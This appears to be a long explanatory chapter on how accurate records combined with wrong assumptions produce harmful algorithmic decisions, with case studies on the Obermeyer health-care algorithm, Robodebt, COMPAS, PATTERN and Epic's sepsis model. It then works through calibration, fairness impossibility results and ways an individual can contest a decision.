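The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They first checked the scores against cost and found that the algorithm predicted it well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. When the researchers checked the scores against health, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not just due to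 which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

Both results can be true because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work even when they have insurance. Black patients may also trust the health system less, or doctors may treat them differently. The study's data can't show how much each of these contributes. Whatever the reasons, the lower costs were real, and an algorithm that predicted them perfectly would have had the same fault.

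### What would a better target have changed?

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which fixing the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation therefore uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm can only predict.

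A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their target, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
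| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubles the share of Black patients and finds more of the illness and less of the cost. So the choice involves a trade-off only for a health system that wants to find the most expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that such programs mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending, so total cost is a rather poor target even for saving money.

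Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but their decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from among those with similar scores. A difference that small could easily be chance.

A patient who suspected a problem could not have found it in her own claims, which were all accurate. Finding it required the scores and health records of thousands of people. The industry's own tests would have missed it because they used the same stand-in. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

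The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. But a count of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from extra help, which is what the program is meant to provide. Health systems assume that the people who would benefit are those with the greatest needs, but the study did not test that assumption. The count may also miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor.

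### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division rather than a trained model. Centrelink, the agency that pays social security benefits, bases many of them on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients must report. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an automated system compared these reports with income records from the tax office. The tax records gave totals for longer periods, so the system spread each total evenly over the fortnights, a method officials called *income averaging*.

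Murphy (2021) sets out the later steps in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment. If the averages suggested that someone had been overpaid, the system sent a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If the person didn't reply, or didn't send enough evidence to explain the difference, the system assumed they had earned the averaged amount in every fortnight. It then calculated a debt and demanded payment.

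Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the second half. (All sums are in Australian dollars.) She claims benefits only while she is out of work. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

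| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit Mia received | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged pay | None claimed | $200 |

The system concludes that Centrelink overpaid Mia by $400 in each of 13 fortnights, and it sends her a bill for $5,200. She owes nothing. The tax office has her income right, and she reported her earnings correctly every fortnight. The two records would conflict only if her pay had been steady. If Mia asked for an input check on the tax record, the check would confirm the $26,000.

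Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits are especially unlikely to. Murphy pointed out that many of them have casual, part-time or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, adds in an article for Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

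A mismatch was still a fair reason to ask someone a question. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that were not based on averaging, and officials had calculated most of these from payslips, bank statements and other information that people sent in. Problems arose when people sent too little information or none. They often had to find payslips from several years earlier, sometimes from former employers. The legal magazine LSJ describes this as shifting the burden of proof from Centrelink to the recipient. It reports that officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. If the government had compared averaged incomes with payslips for even a few hundred people before it started, it would have seen how often the two differed.

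### An unlawful scheme

Robodebt was also unlawful, so it is only partly an example of valid rules leading to a wrong conclusion. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, and an average over a longer period could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the public inquiry's account of how the scheme went ahead. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The department later advised that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

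A procedural check on the government's authority should therefore have stopped the scheme. But the legal fault was separate from the factual one. If Parliament had passed a law letting Centrelink treat averaged pay as proof of fortnightly pay, Mia's bill would have been lawful, but she would still have been asked to repay money she had been entitled to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found both that averaging had not produced accurate results and that it had not complied with the law.

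By 30 May 2017, less than two years after the scheme began, the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he warned about the problem that year too. The government neither followed the tribunal's decisions nor appealed against them so that a court could settle the question. It continued the practice for another two and a half years before accepting, in a test case on 27 November 2019, that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

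The government agreed to cancel these debts and refund the money. In June 2021 Murphy approved a class action settlement of a further $112 million, including legal costs. He saw little evidence at that point that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

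That appeal ended in a new agreement in September 2025. The government would pay up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, on top of the $112 million. Rowland announced the agreement for the government in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, saying it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. Beach approved it in June 2026. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt demand contributed to the death. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered to claim, and the scheme had cost the government more than $2.4 billion, which is roughly the total of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. AAP News' *Compensation payouts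 to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that people would get their money before the end of the year. But Beach's judgment estimated that the last fixed payments would be made in February 2027 and the last individually assessed ones in July 2028.

### True records and false assumptions

In all three cases the records were accurate, but an assumption used to draw the conclusion from them was wrong. Correcting a person's file could not remove the error, because the assumption was not in the file. Robodebt's designers wrote their assumption into the system as arithmetic, which a lawyer or an accountant could read and object to. The care algorithm's developers adopted theirs when they chose what it would predict, and only health records from outside the system showed that it was false. The third assumption, that patients with asthma would still get intensive care after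 a model rated them as low risk, came with the hospital's records without anyone choosing it. People found it only because one of the methods happened to produce rules that a doctor could read.

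## When is a risk score wrong?

A single outcome can prove a risk score wrong only if the score was 0% or 100%. Suppose a bank puts Nora's risk of default at 23% and refuses her a loan, but she borrows from another bank and repays. The first bank can answer that it expected 77 out of every 100 such applicants to repay. Nora had a 77% chance of repaying if her true risk was 23%, and an 88% chance if it was 12%, so her repayment favours the lower figure only slightly, by 88 to 77.

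Errors in a score show up across many people. A score is *calibrated* if, among people with a 20% risk score, about 20% have the outcome, and so on for every other value. In symbols, for every score *v*:

Pr(default | score = *v*) = *v*

The bank can check a score of 20% by counting the defaults among 100 borrowers who received it. If the score is right, the bank should expect 20 defaults, give or take about eight, so 35 would be strong evidence that the score is too low. A count from only ten borrowers means little, because even if the score is right, there is about a one in nine chance that none of them defaults.

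A score can match the outcomes for everyone together and still be too high for some groups and too low for others. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore require the match to hold within each group separately. COMPAS produces ranks from one to ten instead of percentages, so the most anyone can ask of it is that each rank goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group. (This is a weak test, because a tool that ranked everyone in exactly the wrong order could pass it.)

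*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that COMPAS fails even that test for sex in data from Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treats all sevens alike will therefore be too harsh on women. The obvious remedy is to take each defendant's sex into account, which is what Loomis objected to.

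### How scores become miscalibrated

A score may fit the people it was built on but not the people it is used on. *External validation of a prediction model for surgical site infection* (2018) tested an existing model on Western European patients who had had spine surgery. Among those with a predicted infection risk of about 30%, only 10% got an infection.

The model can still rank people well after such a change. *Prediction modelling of inpatient neonatal mortality in high-mortality settings* (2020) tested two models that predict which newborns will die in hospital. On new data, their AUCs fell only slightly, from 0.92 and 0.91 to 0.89 for both. But for one of them, the babies' odds of dying were about half what the model predicted, so a predicted risk of 20% meant a real risk of about 11%. This model predicts risk from the treatments that doctors prescribe, and doctors in the new data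 prescribed all of them more often, so a prescription probably no longer indicated as high a risk.

Developers sometimes cause miscalibration by training a model on a sample with too many people who had the outcome. Defaults are rare, so a bank might build its training data from 1,000 borrowers who defaulted and 1,000 who repaid. If only 10% of real borrowers default, the odds of default are 1 to 1 in the sample but 1 to 9 in reality. The model will then overstate everyone's odds of default by a factor of nine. Someone with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 50%, and someone with a true risk of 20% gets 69%. The applicants' ranking doesn't change, so the AUC doesn't reveal the error. The bank can correct the scores by dividing the odds by nine, if it has a record of how it built the sample and knows the true default rate.

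Missing outcomes are harder to repair. Suppose a loan officer interviewed 100 self-employed loan applicants and approved the 40 who impressed her. Four of them defaulted. Of the 60 she turned away, 18 would have defaulted, but nobody knows that. A model trained on the bank's records gives self-employed applicants a 10% risk of default, when the true figure is 22%. As with the asthma patients, testing the model on held-out records would only confirm the wrong figure.

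Courts have a similar problem with arrest data. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor drug crimes. A model can therefore be calibrated for arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe reflect actual offending more accurately.

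### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems makes software for hospital records. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported a much higher figure. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests.

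The first version was also poorly calibrated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one fault may have been its use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's score partly reflected the doctor's opinion.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong and colleagues studied it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site. But the same score still meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At each site's threshold for catching 60% of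 cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, warn against reading the score as a percentage, which a doctor could easily do because it runs from 0 to 100. They ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and found that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. By their usual definition, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average gap between score and actual risk was about five percentage points. Giving every patient a score of zero would have produced a gap of only 2.9 points, but the scores would have been useless. The model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.89, so a hospital that sets its own alarm level can use it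 without treating the score as a probability.

Even these tests may overstate the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients whom doctors had tested and treated for infection, so they missed untreated cases. An alarm may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that put a patient in the sepsis group. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

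### Calibrated scores that refuse safe borrowers

A bank's risk scores can be calibrated even if they use very little information. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, half with a 5% risk of default and half with a 25% risk. The bank could tell the two groups apart by their incomes and credit histories, but it looks only at the address and scores everyone 15%. If it lends to all of them, 25 people from the safer half and 125 from the riskier half default. That is 15% of the district, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But if the bank refuses anyone who scores above 10%, it refuses everyone, including the 500 people whose risk is only 5%.

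Corbett-Davies and Goel use this kind of case to argue that calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. Where Black applicants live in districts with high default rates, a bank that wanted to avoid Black customers could score people by address alone. If Black and white residents of each district default equally often, the scores will pass a calibration check for each race. Ben's bank refused him because it left out a protected trait, whereas this bank leaves out ordinary financial facts, which a bank may do on purpose or through inexperience.

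The trick works because merging people into one group and giving them all the group's average risk always produces a calibrated score. It can also work in people's favour. With a cut-off of 20%, the bank in the example would approve the whole district, including 500 people whose risk is 25%. So a calibration check should also look at what information the bank had but didn't use. Corbett-Davies and Goel would have the bank estimate risk as well as it can from all the available information, then apply one cut-off to everyone.

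*Multicalibration* goes some way towards this. It requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a long list, where the groups can overlap and can combine several facts, such as "self-employed, under 30, no missed payments". For every group *g* on the list and every score *v*:

Pr(default | score = *v*, member of *g*) ≈ *v*

If the list for the district includes people with good credit histories, who are the safe half, the score of 15% fails because only 5% of them default. The developer lowers their scores to 5%, raises the others to 25%, and looks for the next group whose scores don't match its default rate. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap. For the safe half, that is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The error can't go below zero, so the process has to end.

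The answer is partial because the list can contain only groups that the bank's records identify. No list will separate Nora from people who moved because they couldn't pay the rent unless somebody records why she moved. Long lists also include small groups with too few defaults to tell a real gap from chance. Even calibrated models that use the same facts can give the same person different scores, as Höltgen and Oliver's three models did.

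### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased. Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why both were right.

ProPublica was comparing *false positive rates*. A false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who don't have the outcome. Northpointe was comparing *precision*, the share of flagged people who do have it. The third quantity needed is the *miss rate*, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − miss rate) × *pN* of them. For every correctly flagged person, it wrongly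 flags (1 − precision)/precision others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − *p*)*N* who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's equation:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each:

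| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With the precision and miss rate in the table, those base rates would produce false positive rates of 42% and 26%. Northpointe could have made these rates equal only by letting precision or miss rates differ between the races.

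Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result that doesn't depend on any cut-off. They ask for a score that is calibrated within each group. They also want people who have the outcome to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who don't. Let *u* be the average score of people with the outcome, and *w* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so:

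*p* = *p*·*u* + (1 − *p*)·*w*

which rearranges to

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *w*/(1 − *u*)

If *u* and *w* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is *u* = 1 and *w* = 0, where the rearrangement would divide by zero. In that case prediction is perfect, and everyone who has the outcome scores 100% while everyone else scores 0%. The three conditions can't hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies equally to a judge working from experience.

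These results still allow calibrated scores to have equal error rates at a shared cut-off in some cases. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when this is possible and report a method that achieves it for COMPAS. For example, suppose that in a group with a 50% base rate, half the people score 70% and half score 30%. In a group with a 30% base rate, 42% of people score 50% and the rest score 15.5%. All four scores are calibrated. With a cut-off of 40%, the false positive rate and the miss rate are both 30% in each group. Precision differs, however, because flagged people have a 70% risk in the first group and a 50% risk in the second, so the scores fail Northpointe's measure instead of ProPublica's.

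Corbett-Davies and Goel think that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of unfairness. Suppose the police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and the courts release them all before trial because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, because the number wrongly detained stays the same while the number who never reoffend grows. The system then looks fairer by that measure, although the policy is harmful. Making predictions worse can have the same effect. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants in the Broward data less accurate, the false positive rates became equal once the AUC for that group had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. Who was detained then depended largely on chance rather than on how dangerous they were.

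This is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of bias, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because the defence relies on the recorded base rates of 51% and 39%. If some of that difference comes from how the police choose whom to arrest, so does some of the gap in false positive rates.

### PATTERN

COMPAS was at least roughly calibrated by race, but PATTERN, a tool used in the US federal prison system, isn't. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes. Those whom PATTERN rates as minimum or low risk can earn five more, so a rating that is too high can delay someone's release.

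A 2018 law requires the government to re-test PATTERN every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN's four scales, for general and violent reoffending by men and women, had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 when based on each prisoner's last assessment. But the general scales overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. A Black prisoner was less likely to be rearrested or returned to custody than a white prisoner with the same score.

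The first versions had the same fault, and a rebuilt version adopted in 2022 neither fixed it nor made it worse. Officials have since moved the boundaries between risk levels, which reduced the racial effect. They are also exploring whether to predict reconviction instead of rearrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, these figures understate the overprediction. The simplest statistical remedy would be to score each race on its own scale, as Wisconsin does for men and women, but US courts treat any government decision based explicitly on race as suspect.

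### How many outcomes does a check need?

The government could find this fault because it had outcomes for tens of thousands of people. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how precisely anyone can measure calibration with a limited number of known outcomes. The quantity to measure is the *calibration error*, the average gap between what a model predicts and what happens. Wang proves that with *m* cases drawn at random, no method can guarantee an estimate closer than roughly

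(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3)

Here *ε* is the model's error rate, and *L* limits how sharply the gap can change from one score to the next. Suppose a bank's model predicts that its borrowers will repay, 10% of them don't, and *L* is 1. With 10,000 finished loans, the floor is the cube root of 0.1/10,000, or about 2.2 percentage points. Halving it would require eight times as many loans. These numbers are only a rough guide because the formula leaves out a constant and a slowly changing factor.

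Checking whether a score is calibrated for a minority group takes a much larger sample. If 5% of borrowers belong to the group, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 500 of them, and the floor for that group is nearly six points. To bring it down to 2.2 points, the bank would need 200,000 loans, 20 times as many. The PATTERN data included 96 Asian women, of whom one was rearrested for violence within three years, and one arrest is too few to tell whether the violence scale is calibrated for Asian women.

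More accurate models also take more cases to check. The floor falls as *ε* falls, but an auditor must check a model that is rarely wrong more precisely. To measure the calibration error to within half the error rate, an auditor needs about 800 cases for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and about 80,000 for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

Wang's most general result is that no check can establish calibration without true outcomes. Wang proves this by comparing two possible worlds in which a model gives the same people exactly the same scores. The scores are right in one world and all off by some amount in the other. Someone who sees only the people's files, the scores and the workings of the model can't tell which world they are in, so their estimate of the error must be the same in both. In at least one world, that estimate is wrong by at least half the amount. The same limit applies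 to input checks, procedural checks and any AI system that reviews the model without knowing the outcomes, however capable it is.

That result needs almost no assumptions, but it concerns only what can be guaranteed. A bank that found its model calibrated last year may reasonably expect it to be calibrated this year if its customers and the economy haven't changed. That expectation relies on an assumption about the world, and the spine surgery patients show how such an assumption can fail.

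The cube-root floor is less secure because it assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with the score and that many scores lie close together, near the model's average accuracy. These assumptions may hold for a bank whose customers are mostly good risks, but they fit a tool like COMPAS badly. COMPAS has only ten possible scores, so an auditor can count outcomes at each one. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over the ten scores and about 10% have the outcome, the rate at each score can be estimated to about one percentage point, which is better than the floor of 2.2.

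Wang's experiments used language models answering standard test questions, so they don't establish how well the formula works for decisions about people. The estimates of *L* ranged from 1 to 5, and a value of 5 would raise the floor by about 70%. The paper also shows signs of haste, because its abstract and main text give different figures for one of the main findings (80% and 89%), and it reports an error rate of 100% for one model.

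Wang overstates how much data it would take to check a medical imaging system for ten groups under the EU's AI Act. On Wang's own assumptions, the roughly 700,000 labelled cases available would be enough. Wang calculates that the check could take 1.25 million, by adding up a separate sample of 125,000 for each group. But a single random sample of 125,000 would contain at least 6,250 people from every group that makes up 5% or more of the population, which is the number the formula requires.

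An auditor who can choose which cases to label does better still. The floor falls to about the square root of *ε*/*m*, or 0.3 points for the bank with 10,000 loans, and no longer depends on *L*. A hospital can choose cases by having doctors review selected patient files. A bank can follow up only the people it lent to, so to learn about applicants like Nora it would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses.

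## Can one person show that the conclusion about them is wrong?

Approving some applicants at random would teach the bank about people like Nora, but Nora wants to show that it was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *normatively contestable* if it misjudges the person and *epistemically contestable* if it misjudges what the person's facts warrant. ("Normative" refers here only to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that is a good aim.)

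Nora would settle the matter if she could prove that the bank misjudged her, but nobody can observe a repayment that hasn't happened. A student accused of cheating is in a better position, because she either cheated or didn't, and her early drafts may show which. Nora can realistically hope to prove only that her facts didn't justify the refusal.

### What explanations can show

Many researchers expect explanations of a model's behaviour to help people prove a conclusion about them wrong. If an explanation conflicts with common sense, the person can point to the conflict as a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on counterfactual explanations and two other popular methods. *LIME* fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of the file, which shows whether each input raises or lowers the score. *Anchors* looks for a few facts that almost guarantee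 the same decision for similar files, such as "self-employed and moved three times".

In a set of German credit records, they found an applicant whom a model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money raised this applicant's score. Hardly anyone would defend that, but it doesn't follow that the refusal was wrong. The model may be wrong about the person asking for 1,344 or about the nearly identical person asking for 1,382, and perhaps it should have refused both. (Errors in this model are no surprise. The researchers let it overfit on purpose, and it was right 68% of the time, when approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.)

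They also construct an example in which the true answers are known. A single number *x* between 0 and 1 describes each applicant, and the applicant's true chance of repaying is exactly *x*. The bank approves people whose chance is at least 50%. Its model estimates the chance as

2*x* if *x* is below 0.5, and 2 − 2*x* otherwise,

so it approves applicants between about 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and a refusal. A counterfactual explanation tells her that someone at 0.26 would get 52% and be approved. She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision, and she is right. But their true chances are 20% and 26%, so the bank should refuse both. The explanation has exposed a mistake in the other applicant's favour.

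LIME can prove even less. For an applicant at 0.60, it would show the estimate falling as *x* rises, even though the true chance rises. The model's estimates around 0.60 are wrong but still above 50%, so it rightly approves this applicant and everyone like her.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, the model must be wrong somewhere near the person, but not necessarily about the person. Almost every model is wrong somewhere. The intuition may also be mistaken, since a bank can properly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. An odd explanation is still a good reason to look more closely at a case. (Language models add another difficulty, because the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the answer.)

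### A wrong fact or a missing one

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. The simplest is a wrong fact whose correction would change the result. They would give people *what-if access*, a limited number of chances to run the model on other inputs. Nora could then find out whether correcting the record of her debts would change the decision before she spent weeks proving what she owed.

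A decision can also be wrong because the model lacked a relevant fact. Suppose 100 applicants have files exactly like Nora's. Fifty moved house for work, and six of these would default. The other 50 moved for other reasons, and 17 of these would default. The model's estimate of 23% is then right for the file, and the file's contents justify the refusal. But Nora moved for work, so her risk is 12%, and the bank should approve her once it knows why she moved.

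The bank has never recorded why people move, so neither side knows the 12%. Nora has to argue that her delivery contracts make her a much better risk than her file suggests, and the bank has to judge how much better without using its model. Landau and colleagues would guarantee people the chance to make such an argument when the decision is made by government. They say that if the law grants medically necessary care, a patient must be free to show necessity with facts that the software doesn't use.

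Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that an ideal model makes no more false decisions, on average, when it has extra facts. As stated, the result is reliable only for a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank approves only people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have an 82% chance. It approves them all, and 18 default. A new fact then divides them into 50 people with a 94% chance and 50 with a 70% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 35 of whom would have repaid, and approves the first, three of whom default, so false decisions rise from 18 to 38.

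The argument still holds if we count costs instead of errors. An 80% threshold makes sense for a bank that loses four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. If turning away one good customer counts as a loss of 1, more facts reduce the bank's total loss from 72 to 47. More facts therefore help the bank on average, but they can increase the number of people it wrongly refuses.

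### When equally good models disagree

The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Researchers call this a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Given Nora's file, 40 of the models approve her and 60 reject her.

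Her facts warrant either approval or refusal. If they warrant approval, 60 of the models are wrong about her, and if they warrant refusal, 40 are. A model picked at random from the 100 is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 0.4. In general:

Pr(wrong about this person) ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The bound assumes that the facts on her file are correct. If they aren't, all 100 models have been judging somebody else.

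The 0.4 is also easy to misread, because it applies to a model picked at random before anyone knows what it decided, and Nora already knows that hers refused her. Her refusal is certainly wrong if her facts warrant approval, and certainly right if they warrant refusal, in which case the 40 approvals are the mistakes. The split doesn't show which. To conclude that her own refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, she would also have to assume that the share of models giving each answer equals the probability that the answer is right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the related point that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it was correct.

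The split does show that the bank's data don't settle Nora's case, so the bank can't defend the refusal merely by pointing to the model's accuracy. That seems a good reason for a person to review her application, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically. It also matters how widely the models' estimates vary. If they all put her chance of repaying between 78% and 82%, she is just close to the cutoff, but if they range from 50% to 95%, the models' estimates for people like her are unreliable.

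Agreement among models proves even less than disagreement does. A hundred models trained on the pneumonia records could all predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and the bound would then be zero.

The number of people who could use such evidence varies. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models from the records of a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to predict reoffending. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the prisoners in the test, and most of the cases where results differed were near the threshold. The models also had to meet extra conditions, such as never raising a prisoner's predicted risk for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made them more alike.

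Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score any of the models produces, as a "built-in appeal" that nobody has to file. Compared with models chosen for accuracy alone, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They justify this by the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A bank has no such principle, and following the most generous of 100 models would mean lending under a looser threshold than the one it chose.

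### Errors that leave no trace

Later events won't show that Nora was right either, because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this problem, which researchers call *selective labels*. The bank does find out when someone it lends to defaults.

The gap in the records can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender, which refused 337,277 of them. Nearly 181,000 applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan, so the company's records for that year contain no evidence about how such people repay.

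*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data from a lender in Spain that approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted normally. The gap suggests that most refusals were sound, but the random sample must also have differed from the lender's usual applicants in some way. The lender had accepted 39,579 people and refused 18,047, so even if every refused applicant had been approved and fallen behind, the overall rate would have been only 58%. Still, about a third of the people approved at random repaid, and an ordinary lender's records would not show which of the people it refused would have done the same.

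A partial solution is to see how refused applicants handle their other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this for US mortgage applicants, checking whether they missed payments on debts such as credit cards and car loans over the next two years. The refused applicants did worse on average. Nora could offer similar evidence about herself, but it might mislead. If she loses her contracts because she couldn't replace the van, she may fall behind on her credit card and seem to confirm the bank's prediction.

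Some errors can be detected, but only across many cases, as the care algorithm's was. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes pooling people's reports to determine whether a bad experience is isolated or part of a pattern. On mortgage decisions and reports of vaccine side effects, its method needed fairly few reports to correctly identify the groups that suffered most harm. The method depends on assumptions about who reports, since a group that complains more readily can look worse treated than it is.

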